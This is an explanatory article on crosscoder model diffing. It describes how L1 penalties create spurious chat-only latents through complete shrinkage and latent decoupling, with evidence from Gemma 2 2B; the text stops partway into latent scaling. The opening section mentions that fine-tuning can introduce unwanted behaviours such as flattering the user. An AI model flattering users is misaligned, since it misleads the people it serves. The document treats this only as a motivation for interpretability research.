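# Spurious model-exclusive latents and other artifacts of crosscoder diffing

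## How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder is a small neural network that describes the internal activity of two language models with one shared list of concepts, called *latents*. Researchers use it for *model diffing*, the study of how related models differ internally. Most often they compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with a chat assistant made by training that model further (fine-tuning). Some latents appear to belong to both models and others to only one. These model-exclusive latents attract the most attention because they seem to show what fine-tuning added or removed. A model-exclusive latent is spurious if the other model also represents the concept. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced many spurious latents to a penalty in the crosscoder's training objective.

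Model diffing is appealing mostly because a list of changes should be easier to check than a whole model. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the training before it, so its effects should be limited. It is also the stage at which some unwanted behaviours enter, such as a tendency to flatter the user. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, compare model diffing to software review, where a reviewer reads only the changes since the last version. They trace the idea to an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2018. They introduced the crosscoder themselves, building on an older tool, the sparse autoencoder.

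### Activations, directions and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs an *activation* for every token, a vector of several thousand numbers that the next layer takes as input. Interpretability researchers commonly work on the assumption that a model encodes a concept as a direction in the space of these vectors. Under this assumption, the further an activation extends along the direction for "the user is asking for a summary", the more strongly that concept is present at the token.

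A space of *d* dimensions can have only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but models seem to represent many more concepts than that. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, they do this with directions that overlap slightly, which does little harm as long as few concepts occur on any one input. The overlap makes concepts harder to measure, since an activation can extend some way along one concept's direction merely because a concept with a nearby direction is present.

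A sparse autoencoder tries to pull the overlapping directions apart. Its encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{h}$ into a long list of numbers $f_1, f_2, \dots$, none of them negative and most of them zero. Each $f_j$ is the strength of one latent on that input. The decoder holds one vector $\mathbf{d}_j$ for each latent, multiplies it by $f_j$, and adds up the results (plus a constant) to get a reconstruction $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ of the original activation. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write the quantity that training minimises, averaged over many inputs, as

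$$\|\mathbf{h}-\tilde{\mathbf{h}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, known as an L1 penalty, penalizes every active latent, and λ sets how strongly. The penalty includes the length $\|\mathbf{d}_j\|$ because training could otherwise halve every $f_j$ and double every decoder vector, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. With a well-chosen λ, only a small fraction of the latents are active on a given input; the average number active per input is called L0. Researchers name the latents after training, by reading the texts on which each latent is most active and guessing what they have in common.

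### One activation, two decoders

Lindsey and colleagues first designed the crosscoder to follow a concept through several layers of a single model. The same construction works if the activations come from two models instead. For each piece of text one runs both models and records their activations at the same layer and the same token, $\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x)$ and $\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x)$. A single encoder takes in both:

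$$f_j(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{base}}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x) + \mathbf{e}_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{chat}}$ are learned vectors, $b_j$ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces a negative result with zero. The outcome is one number per latent and input, common to the two models. The decoders are separate. With $m$ standing for either base or chat, and $\mathbf{b}^{m}$ for a learned constant vector, the reconstruction of each model's activation is

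$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{m}(x) = \mathbf{b}^{m} + \sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{m}$$

A latent has one activation function and two decoder vectors, which may differ in direction as well as length. It is a single concept because it is active on the same inputs for both models. Even when $\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}$ is zero, the base model's activation still enters into $f_j$ through the encoder, so the latent is exclusive only in that it contributes to the other model's reconstruction and not the base model's.

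The loss of the L1 crosscoder adds the two reconstruction errors and penalises each latent by its activation times the *sum* of its decoder lengths:

$$\|\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}-\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}-\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \mu\sum_j f_j\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

This is the form in Lindsey and colleagues' note, with the weight μ written out. Minder and colleagues print the errors without the squares and give each a weight of one half, but their penalty is the same.

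Instead of training a crosscoder, one could concatenate the two models' activations and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the resulting vector. Minder and colleagues show that this gives the same encoder and the same reconstructions. Only the penalty changes, because it uses the length of the combined decoder vector, $\sqrt{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$, instead of the sum of the two decoder vectors' lengths.

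Suppose a latent has a chat decoder vector of length 1 and a base decoder vector of length 0.1. Under the sum, the penalty factor is 1.1, and deleting the base vector lowers it by 0.1. Under the joint length, the factor is about 1.005, so the same deletion lowers it by only 0.005, a twentieth as much. The joint length barely penalizes a short second vector, while the sum penalizes each unit of its length as much as a unit of the longer vector's.

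Lindsey and colleagues knew of this choice and used the sum in all their experiments. They acknowledge that the joint length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and L0, and suggest it for applications where finding model-specific latents is unimportant. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, a later group also at Anthropic, say more directly that summing the lengths encourages latents to be exclusive to one model, and that the joint length does not produce exclusive latents. The division into shared and exclusive latents therefore depends partly on the penalty, so it can't be taken directly as a fact about the two models.

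### Scoring a latent by its two decoder lengths

Nothing in the loss labels a latent as shared or exclusive. The label comes after training, from a comparison of the two decoder lengths. Minder and colleagues use the *relative norm difference* ("norm" being the mathematical word for length):

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\ \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

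Take a latent with a chat decoder vector of length 2 and a base decoder vector of length 0.5. The difference is 1.5, which divided by the larger length gives 0.75, and half of 1.75 is 0.875. Equal lengths give 0.5, a base length of zero gives 1, and a chat length of zero gives 0. The cut-offs translate into plain ratios of length:

| Label | Score | Decoder lengths |
|---|---|---|
| base-only | 0 to 0.1 | chat vector at most one fifth as long as the base vector |
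| shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | shorter vector at least four fifths as long as the longer one |
| chat-only | 0.9 to 1 | base vector at most one fifth as long as the chat vector |

The example latent, at 0.875, is just outside the chat-only band and has no label, like every other latent between the bands. A chat-only latent can have a nonzero base decoder vector. The term "chat-only" describes only the lengths of the decoder vectors, so the base model may or may not have the concept. When a model is fine-tuned for something other than chat, the corresponding label is "fine-tuning-only".

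Scores from different papers are not always directly comparable. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning, divides the base length by the sum of the two lengths, so a latent exclusive to the base model scores 1 instead of 0. Subtracting this score from 1 makes the two scales run in the same direction, but the values still differ. The latent described above scores 0.8 instead of 0.875, and a latent at the chat-only boundary of 0.9 scores about 0.83. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set their limits for exclusive latents at 0.05 and 0.95, which is stricter than the bands in the table under either formula.

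### Three clusters in Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published the first crosscoder comparison of a model with its fine-tuned version in October 2024. They trained a crosscoder with one million latents (which they call features) on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model, and its base model. When they plotted the relative decoder lengths, the latents fell into three groups. The great majority had decoder vectors of similar length in both models. The other two groups, one for each model, each contained between four and five thousand latents, less than half a per cent of the dictionary, with almost all of their decoder length in that model.

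The authors took the outer clusters as candidates for concepts that the model had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning. This was a natural reading because clean gaps separated the groups, which suggests that a latent really is either shared or exclusive. If the scores had spread evenly from 0 to 1, any cut-off would have been arbitrary. Some examples also fit this reading, such as latents exclusive to the base model that represented exchanges between a human and an assistant at odds with how Claude is trained to behave. In the middle cluster, the two decoder vectors of almost every shared latent pointed in nearly the same direction, as expected. The exceptions were a few thousand shared latents whose vectors had low or even negative correlation. The authors suspected that the fine-tuned model was using these old concepts in new ways.

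They ask readers to treat the note like results presented at a lab meeting, and they call the model-diffing experiments "very preliminary". They say that they cherry-picked the examples and that most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable. This last admission deserves more weight than its place in the text suggests. If the outer clusters were a clean list of what fine-tuning had taught the model, a reader who knows what the fine-tuning was for should understand a good share of the entries. They described the picture as mixed. Still, the hypothesis that model-specific latents are concepts introduced by fine-tuning was now in circulation, and Minder and colleagues set out to test it.

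### The Gemma 2 2B test bed

Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models, so Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment on two models that anyone can download, Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B and its instruction-tuned chat version. Most of the detailed evidence on false latents comes from this pair.

They recorded activations at layer 13 of 26 because they expected representations to be richest in the middle of a model. The training text was 100 million tokens of web pages from FineWeb and 100 million tokens of chatbot conversations from LMSYS. They trained two crosscoders on these activations, each with a dictionary of 73,728 latents, or 32 for each dimension of the activation. The L1 crosscoder uses the loss given above. The BatchTopK crosscoder drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest latent activations in each batch of inputs.

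The authors aimed for an L0 of 100 in both crosscoders to make the comparison fair. They could set this directly for the BatchTopK crosscoder, but for the L1 crosscoder they could only approach it by adjusting the penalty μ. L0 was about 112 after the first pass over the data, so they raised μ slightly for the second pass to bring it down. On held-out text, the trained L1 crosscoder explained 83.6% of the variance in the base model's activations and 84.9% in the chat model's, compared with 88.1% and 87.0% for the BatchTopK crosscoder. Both leave a good deal of the variance unexplained, the L1 crosscoder somewhat more.

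Each latent started training with identical weights for the two models, which gives a relative norm difference of exactly 0.5, so any imbalance between its decoder vectors arose during training. The chat model's activations have larger norms overall than the base model's, which shifts the whole distribution of scores to the right. A latent that serves both models equally well can therefore score a little above 0.5.

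The histogram for the L1 crosscoder showed the same three groups that Lindsey and colleagues had seen, with a substantial cluster at the chat-only end. The BatchTopK crosscoder, trained on the same activations, had far fewer latents there. The two dictionaries were the same size and had nearly the same sparsity, but they differed greatly in how many latents appeared exclusive to the chat model, so at least one of them had to be misleading.

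If the base model has no trace of a concept, a base decoder vector for it would only add to the error and the penalty, so training should shrink that vector to zero. The usual reading of the outer clusters also relies on the converse, that the base model lacks a concept if training has driven the latent's base decoder vector to zero. Minder and colleagues asked whether this holds. It is a less safe inference because a decoder vector records what the crosscoder puts into its *reconstruction* of the base model's activation, which can differ from the activation itself.

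## Complete shrinkage: the penalty erases a weak base-model direction

The penalty in the L1 crosscoder can drive a latent's base decoder vector to zero even when the base model's activations contain the latent's concept. Minder and colleagues call this *complete shrinkage*. It is the extreme form of a known problem in sparse autoencoders trained on a single model, where the same kind of penalty makes latents activate too weakly.

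### Feature suppression in a single model

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, call the older problem in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) *feature suppression*. It arises because training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on latent strength, weighted by λ. Suppose a concept extends an activation by exactly 1 along its direction whenever it is present. A latent of strength 1 would reconstruct it perfectly. Lowering the strength to 0.99 adds only 0.0001 to the squared error but takes 0.01λ off the penalty, so for any ordinary λ the weaker latent has the lower loss. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, show that when λ = 1 the best strength is one half.

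Wright and Sharkey work out the general case for a concept that is either on or off. If its true strength is *g*, and the loss divides the squared error by the number of dimensions *d*, the autoencoder learns a strength of *g* − λ*d*/2. Because the penalty subtracts the same amount from every concept, weak concepts lose a larger share of their strength, and those below λ*d*/2 disappear. In their experiments λ was 0.002 and *d* was 512, so the formula gives a cut-off of about 0.51.

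They looked for the effect in Pythia-70m, a very small open language model, by comparing the length of each reconstruction with that of the original activation. In the first five layers, the reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the originals. The last layer showed almost no shrinkage. When they retrained the decoders without the penalty, the weakly active latents grew by the largest factor, as the formula predicts. But frequently active latents also grew more than rarely active ones, and the formula does not include frequency. Subtracting a constant is therefore a good first approximation of shrinkage in a real dictionary, but it does not fully explain it.

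Statisticians have long known that the Lasso, a form of regression with an L1 penalty, behaves the same way. One remedy is to use the penalty only to choose the variables, then refit their coefficients without it. Wright and Sharkey similarly froze the encoder, so that each latent stayed active on the same inputs, and retrained the rest without the penalty. This recovered 24% of the predictive accuracy (measured by perplexity) that the language model loses when it runs on reconstructions instead of its own activations. Retraining the encoder as well ruined the sparsity by making far more latents active.

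Later designs built the separation into training. In the gated autoencoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, one part decides which latents are active and another estimates how strong they are, and the penalty applies only to the first part. The gated autoencoder's reconstructions showed almost no bias in length, while those of ordinary autoencoders got shorter as the penalty rose. The researchers also corrected the strengths in an ordinary autoencoder without changing its directions, and this gave just a small part of the improvement. So the penalty had also led the autoencoder to learn worse directions, which rescaling cannot fix.

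In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the penalty. Their TopK autoencoder keeps the *k* strongest latents on each input and sets the others to zero. To test for shrinkage, they recorded which latents were active, held the decoder fixed, and searched for the strengths that would give the best reconstruction. The search tended to raise the strengths for an L1 autoencoder but showed no consistent direction for TopK. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeats the test and reports an average increase of nearly a quarter for an L1 autoencoder and no average change for TopK. The penalty may still have some use. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), adding a penalty on activation strength back to TopK made the learned latents more similar across training runs with different random seeds.

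### Why the base vector reaches exactly zero

In an autoencoder for one model, a concept that falls below the cut-off has no latent, so it is missed, but this does not produce a false finding. A crosscoder latent has two decoder vectors, and the penalty can remove one and leave the other. The latent then stays in the dictionary, and its decoder lengths make the concept look exclusive to one model.

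The simplest case is again a concept that is on or off, on the same inputs in both models and along the same direction. When it is on, it extends the base model's activation by $s_{\text{base}}$ and the chat model's by $s_{\text{chat}}$. A single latent carries the concept, with an activation of 1 when the concept is on and 0 when it is off. Training only has to find the lengths of the two decoder vectors, $\ell_{\text{base}}$ and $\ell_{\text{chat}}$. With half the squared error for each model and a penalty weight μ, the loss on an input that contains the concept is

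$$\tfrac{1}{2}(s_{\text{base}}-\ell_{\text{base}})^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(s_{\text{chat}}-\ell_{\text{chat}})^2 + \mu\,(\ell_{\text{base}}+\ell_{\text{chat}})$$

Inputs without the concept add nothing, so its frequency makes no difference here either. The two lengths never appear in the same term, which means that each can be minimised on its own. Consider a vector of length $\ell$ in a model where the concept has strength $s$. Making the vector slightly longer lowers the error at a rate of $s-\ell$ and raises the penalty at a rate of μ. Lengthening pays as long as $s-\ell$ is greater than μ, so the vector grows until $\ell = s-\mu$. If $s$ is no greater than μ, lengthening does not pay even at the start, and the best length is zero:

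$$\ell = \max(0,\ s-\mu)$$

The result is exactly zero because the penalty increases with the vector's length at the same rate however short the vector is. A penalty on the *square* of the length would shorten a weak vector but never remove it, because its rate of increase falls towards zero as the vector gets shorter.

Suppose the concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and μ is 0.4. The learned lengths are then 0.6 and 0, so the relative norm difference is 1.0, the score of a purely chat-only latent. The true strengths would give 0.8, which is between the shared and chat-only bands, so the latent would get no label. The models do differ, since the concept is two and a half times as strong in the chat model, but the base model also has it.

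At this penalty, every concept with a chat strength of 1 and a base strength from 0 to 0.4 scores exactly 1.0. The chat-only band includes base strengths up to 0.52, but would stop at 0.2 if the scores used the true strengths. The penalty also leaves fewer scores in the middle of the scale, because it moves every score that has not reached the end two thirds further from 0.5. A continuous range of concepts can therefore produce a distinct cluster of apparently exclusive latents, and separate clusters are what made the original reading of crosscoders so natural.

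Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, write that a concept only slightly more important in the chat model can lose its base vector entirely. In the example, this happens if the concept is weak in both models compared with the penalty. Strengths of 0.5 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model give a true score of 0.6, just inside the shared band. But the learned lengths are 0.1 for chat and 0 for base, so the score is again 1.0.

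The same argument applies in reverse, so a concept that is weaker in the chat model can become a false base-only latent. In the Gemma 2 2B pair, however, the chat model's activations have larger norms overall, so the base vector is more often at risk of being erased. Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder had more than twice as many chat-only latents as base-only ones, which is consistent with the argument but does not prove it, since chat training may also have added more concepts than it removed.

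### How far the threshold carries over to the printed loss

The exact threshold depends on how the loss measures error. Lindsey and colleagues' note omits the factor of one half, which lowers the threshold from μ to μ/2. Minder and colleagues print the errors unsquared, which changes the threshold more.

If the concept were the only thing in the activation, the printed loss would cause no shrinkage at all at the weights they used. Each unit of length would lower the error term by a half and raise the penalty by only about 0.04, so the vector would grow to its full strength. But a real reconstruction always misses other things too. Let *r* be the length of the remaining error, at right angles to the concept's direction. The loss for one model is then

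$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{r^2+(s-\ell)^2} + \mu\,\ell$$

and setting its slope to zero gives

$$s-\ell = \frac{2\mu\, r}{\sqrt{1-4\mu^2}}$$

For a given *r*, the penalty again subtracts a fixed amount, and a concept weaker than that amount gets no vector. In their second pass over the data, μ was 0.041, which puts this cut-off at about 8% of *r*. Their L1 crosscoder left about 16% of the variance in the base model's activations unexplained, so *r* was far from negligible. Complete shrinkage can therefore happen under either loss. The worked example uses 0.4 only to make the arithmetic easy, and that value is not comparable with their μ.

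### Sum of lengths against joint length

An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the two models' concatenated activations also shrinks its latents. It does not, however, shorten one half of a decoder vector at a different rate from the other. Its penalty in the example is μ times the joint length $L = \sqrt{\ell_{\text{base}}^2+\ell_{\text{chat}}^2}$. Lengthening the base part now raises the penalty at a rate of $\mu\,\ell_{\text{base}}/L$, which is close to zero when the base part is short. Setting the slope of the loss to zero for each part gives

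$$\ell_{\text{base}}\left(1+\frac{\mu}{L}\right)=s_{\text{base}}, \qquad \ell_{\text{chat}}\left(1+\frac{\mu}{L}\right)=s_{\text{chat}}$$

Both true strengths are divided by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. With strengths of 1 and 0.4 and μ = 0.4, the learned lengths are about 0.63 and 0.25. The latent is too weak in both models, but its score is still the correct 0.8. The latent vanishes only when μ reaches the concept's joint strength, about 1.08, and it vanishes from both models at once.

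The following table gives the outcome for the same concept as the penalty rises.

| μ | Lengths under the sum (chat, base) | Score under the sum | Lengths under the joint length (chat, base) | Score under the joint length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00, 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.90, 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.91, 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.75, 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.77, 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.60, 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.63, 0.25 | 0.80 |

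Under the sum, the latent already counts as chat-only at μ = 0.25, while its base vector is still nonzero. A smaller penalty would reduce the distortion, but it would also let more latents be active on each input, which would make the dictionary harder to read.

Penalizing the sum is meant to bring out exclusive latents by removing base vectors that have nothing to reconstruct. In the example, it also removes a base vector that has a modest amount to reconstruct. The two latents then have the same score, so the second is falsely identified as exclusive.

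The joint length preserves the ratio of the two strengths in this example because a single latent carries the concept and nothing overlaps with it. That doesn't necessarily make it better for finding new concepts. In a real dictionary, a latent that truly belongs to the chat model may keep a short base vector, because the joint length penalizes that vector so little. Dumas and colleagues blame the L1 penalty itself, which grows with the total strength of the latents, although the aim is to have few of them active.

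### Where the missing part goes

After the crosscoder deletes a decoder vector, the base model's activation still extends by 0.4 along the concept's direction whenever the concept is on. If no other latent makes up for the deleted vector, the whole 0.4 ends up in the base model's reconstruction error, where anyone who reads only the dictionary will miss it.

The chat model's error also contains 0.4 of the concept, because the penalty subtracts the same amount for both models. But the latent still reconstructs the other 0.6 in the chat model, so the concept is visible in the dictionary.

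The usual repair for feature suppression is to rescale the vector, which cannot work once the vector is zero. The remaining options are to relearn the base vector without the penalty or to look for the concept in the base model's reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues do the latter with the error ratio, which is high if the concept is strongly present in that error.

Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder had chat-only latents with high error ratios. So did a smaller crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently on the same layer of the same two models, so the effect is not peculiar to one training run. In Minder and colleagues' crosscoder, chat-only latents that were active more often tended to have higher error ratios (rank correlation 0.83). The simple threshold does not predict this, but Wright and Sharkey saw a similar pattern in Pythia-70m, where frequently active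 latents were among the most suppressed.

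## Latent decoupling: one shared concept is split between two latents

A crosscoder can learn a false chat-only latent for a concept that is strong in both models and that it reconstructs well in both. The chat-only latent represents the concept for the chat model, while other latents represent it for the base model. Minder and colleagues call this *latent decoupling*. It differs from complete shrinkage, which affects concepts that are weak in the base model and leaves them out of that model's reconstruction.

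In the simplest case of latent decoupling, the crosscoder learns the same concept twice, as one chat-only latent and one base-only latent. Anyone who trusts these labels would conclude that fine-tuning had removed one concept and added a different one, although the concept had not changed.

### Why the L1 loss allows the split

Suppose a latent has an activation of 2 on some input, a base decoder vector of length 0.9 and a chat decoder vector of length 1. Its relative norm difference is 0.55, so it counts as shared. It could be replaced by two latents that copy its encoder weights and so match its activation on every input. One keeps the base decoder vector and has a chat vector of zero, while the other keeps the chat vector and has a base vector of zero.

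Each model's reconstruction is the same as before, because each still receives the same vector multiplied by the same activation. The penalty, leaving out the weight μ, is also the same:

$$2\,(0.9+1) \;=\; 2\,(0.9+0) + 2\,(0+1) \;=\; 3.8$$

Minder and colleagues give the general form for any activation α:

$$\alpha\left(\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\|+\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\|\right) = \alpha\left(\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\|+0\right)+\alpha\left(0+\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

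The two dictionaries therefore have the same loss, but one latent that scored 0.55 has been replaced by two that score 0 and 1. The loss is also unchanged if the original latent keeps half of its base vector and a second latent takes the other half. The penalty is still 3.8, and the original latent scores about 0.78. When two latents are active on the same inputs, the loss does not determine how they divide the decoder vectors.

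The tie arises because the penalty sums the lengths. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum partly so that they could compare a crosscoder's loss with that of separate autoencoders. They note that the penalty in effect measures sparsity across pairs of latent and layer, or pairs of latent and model when the crosscoder compares two models. Two separate autoencoders, one for each model, would have penalties of 1.8 and 2 for the concept above, also 3.8 in total, so the crosscoder's penalty is no lower when one latent represents the concept for both models. Using the joint length instead would break the tie, because the shared latent's penalty would be about 2.7 and the split pair's would still be 3.8.

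Dumas and colleagues describe the split as mathematically equivalent to learning a shared latent, but that equivalence doesn't explain why training would produce a split. In this simple case, splitting takes up a second dictionary entry that could represent something else. Lindsey and colleagues saw the benefit of sharing when they trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model. It reached a substantially lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of latents, because one latent could serve several layers. In the Gemma 2 2B experiment, every latent also started out as shared, and about 73% of the L1 crosscoder's latents (53,569 of 73,728) still counted as shared at the end.

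### When each model also uses the concept alone

The balance changes if the two models use the concept on overlapping but different sets of inputs. Minder and colleagues describe a concept that has the same direction in both models but is sometimes active in only one. Suppose it is active in both models on 1,000 inputs, in only the chat model on another 100, and in only the base model on 100 more, always with a strength of 1.

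An easily readable dictionary would have three latents for this concept: a shared latent for the 1,000 inputs common to both models, a chat-only latent for the chat model's own 100, and a base-only latent for the base model's own 100. The L1 crosscoder can reach the same reconstruction and penalty with two: a chat-only latent active on all 1,100 inputs where the chat model has the concept, and a base-only latent active on all 1,100 where the base model has it.

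| Concept present in | Inputs | Three latents: active, penalty per input | Two latents: active, penalty per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| both models | 1,000 | shared, 2 | chat-only and base-only, 1 + 1 |
| chat model alone | 100 | chat-only, 1 | chat-only, 1 |
| base model alone | 100 | base-only, 1 | base-only, 1 |
| total penalty | | 2,200 | 2,200 |

The chat-only latent in the two-latent dictionary has a relative norm difference of exactly 1, but it is misleading on 1,000 of its 1,100 inputs (91%) because the base model also has the concept on those inputs.

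This time the split saves a dictionary entry. The crosscoder can use that entry for another concept and lower its reconstruction error, so when entries are scarce the two-latent dictionary has the lower loss overall. Whether splitting saves space depends on how the two models use the concept:

| Inputs on which the models use the concept | Entries with a shared latent | Entries with a split |
|---|---|---|
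| always the same | 1 | 2 |
| the same, plus some in one model alone | 2 | 2 |
| the same, plus some in each model alone | 3 | 2 |

The saving appears only in the last row. If fine-tuning extends a concept to new inputs and the chat model still uses it everywhere the base model does, the two dictionaries are also the same size.

Another reason to split the concept is that the two-latent dictionary is easier to encode. Its chat-only latent only has to track the concept's strength in the chat model, so the encoder can read the concept's direction in the chat activation and ignore the base activation. The shared latent in the three-latent dictionary is harder to compute because it must stay at zero unless the concept is present in *both* models. The encoder adds its readings from the two models, so a strong reading from one can give the same sum as moderate readings from both. If the concept's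 strength varies between inputs, no choice of encoder weights gives the ideal shared latent exactly.

On each of the 1,000 common inputs, the split dictionary has two active latents and the other dictionary has one. This difference does not affect the L1 penalty, but a method that limits the number of active latents, such as BatchTopK, favours the shared latent.

Even the three-latent dictionary contains a chat-only latent for a concept that the base model has. That latent accurately marks where the chat model differs, because it is active only on inputs where the base model does not use the concept. But interpreting it as a concept that the base model lacks would be a mistake.

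### Twin latents in the Gemma crosscoder

To find out whether splitting happens in practice, Minder and colleagues searched their L1 crosscoder for pairs of latents that looked like two halves of one concept. They computed the cosine similarity between the chat decoder vector of each of its 3,176 chat-only latents and the base decoder vector of each of its 1,437 base-only latents. In 109 pairs the similarity was above 0.9, which means the two vectors were less than 26 degrees apart. Minder and colleagues call the two latents in such a pair twins.

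Chance cannot explain similarities this high. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude. The crosscoder's shared latents are a better comparison, and in 90% of them the two decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.9. Twins are therefore about as similar as the two decoder vectors of an ordinary shared latent, as they should be if each pair is a shared latent that training has split.

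The 109 pairs include at most 3.4% of the chat-only latents and 7.6% of the base-only ones. But the search could find only the simplest form of decoupling, in which a single base-only latent carries the concept for the base model. Minder and colleagues' definition also allows a combination of latents to carry it, and some of these may be shared latents or have no label. There are also fewer base-only latents than chat-only ones, so at least 1,739 chat-only latents could not have had a twin of their own. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of how common decoupling is. The reconstruction ratio covers more cases because it tests for the concept anywhere in the base model's reconstruction.

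### Whether twins are active on the same inputs

Two latents with the same direction need not be active together. Minder and colleagues measured this with an *activation divergence* score. For each pair they took the largest activation that either latent reached on the training data, after multiplying each latent's activations by the sum of its decoder lengths. They counted an activation as high if it was above 70% of this maximum and as low if it was below 30%. On validation data, the score is then

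$$\text{divergence} = \frac{\text{inputs where one latent is high and the other low}}{\text{inputs where at least one latent is high}}$$

Suppose the maximum for a pair is 50, so high means above 35 and low means below 15. If at least one latent is high on 200 inputs, and the other is low on 120 of these, the divergence is 0.6. A divergence of 1 means the two latents are never strongly active together, while 0 means that whenever one is high, the other is at least moderately active.

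The score can miss overlap between the latents because it measures both against one shared maximum. If one latent never gets above 30% of that maximum, the pair scores 1 even if the two are always active on the same inputs. The score also ignores inputs on which neither latent is high, which may be most of the inputs on which they are active.

About 60% of the 109 pairs were active mainly in different contexts, and some of these almost never overlapped. Others overlapped substantially.

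Latent decoupling predicts pairs that overlap heavily. The concept with 1,000 common inputs and 100 for each model alone would have a divergence of 200/1,200, or about 0.17. A shared latent could have covered most of the inputs for such a pair, but the crosscoder learned two exclusive latents instead.

If the divergence is near 1, both models may instead represent the concept in the same direction but use it on different inputs. A single shared latent could not describe this, because it would add the concept to both reconstructions whenever it activated. In that case, two exclusive latents fairly describe a real difference between the models. The label "chat-only" is still misleading if readers take it to mean that the chat model learned a new concept, since the base model uses the same direction on other inputs.

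Most twins are therefore not clean examples of a split concept. In the larger group, differences in use account for more of the strong activations than splitting does. But a pair with a divergence of 0.7 can still be partly split, since the two latents are active together on the remaining inputs, so Minder and colleagues take the pairs as evidence of both effects.

Lindsey and colleagues suspected a different kind of reuse in Claude 3 Sonnet. It involved shared latents that were active on the same inputs in both models but had different directions, whereas twins with high divergence have the same direction and are active on different inputs. They also suggest that running both models' activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model may suit the second kind of change better. If the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new context, the same latent will be active there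 for the fine-tuned model and inactive for the base model. A crosscoder expresses the difference through model-specific latents, which makes the difference easier to mistake for a new concept.

### The same search in the BatchTopK crosscoder

Minder and colleagues ran a similar search in their BatchTopK crosscoder. The crosscoder had only five base-only latents, too few for a useful comparison, so they compared its 134 chat-only latents with every latent that had a relative norm difference below 0.6. This range includes most shared latents as well as the base-only ones. They found no pair with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

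This agrees with the idea that decoupling is less of a problem without the L1 penalty, but the sample is small. At the L1 crosscoder's rate, 134 chat-only latents would include only four or five twins. The cut-off is also harder to reach in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where only 61% of shared latents have decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9, so a concept split between two latents could more easily fall below the cut-off.

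A variant of BatchTopK supports the loss argument more directly. The standard version ranks each latent once, by its combined contribution to both models. In the variant, Minder and colleagues selected the strongest latents for each model separately, giving each model its own budget of *k* active latents. A shared latent and a split pair then both take one place in each budget, which restores the tie between them. The variant produced more chat-only latents, as they had hoped, but the additional ones showed more decoupling, and the number that passed the latent scaling tests did not rise.

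## Latent scaling: testing whether the base model has the concept

Complete shrinkage and latent decoupling both leave a latent with a base decoder vector of zero, just like a latent for a concept that the base model lacks. To separate these cases, Minder and colleagues ignore the base decoder vector and measure how strongly the latent's chat direction is present in the base model. They call this test *latent scaling* and took the idea from Wright and Sharkey's work on feature suppression. The workshop paper *Latent Scaling Robustly Identifies Chat-Specific Latents in Crosscoders* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) presents the test as a way to remove wrongly included latents from a crosscoder's list of chat-only latents.

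### Fitting one multiplier

On each input, a latent contributes its activation times its chat decoder vector to the chat model's reconstruction. Latent scaling multiplies this contribution by a single number β, the same for all inputs, and picks the β that brings it closest to a set of target vectors. If $\mathbf{y}_i$ is the target on input $x_i$, the problem is

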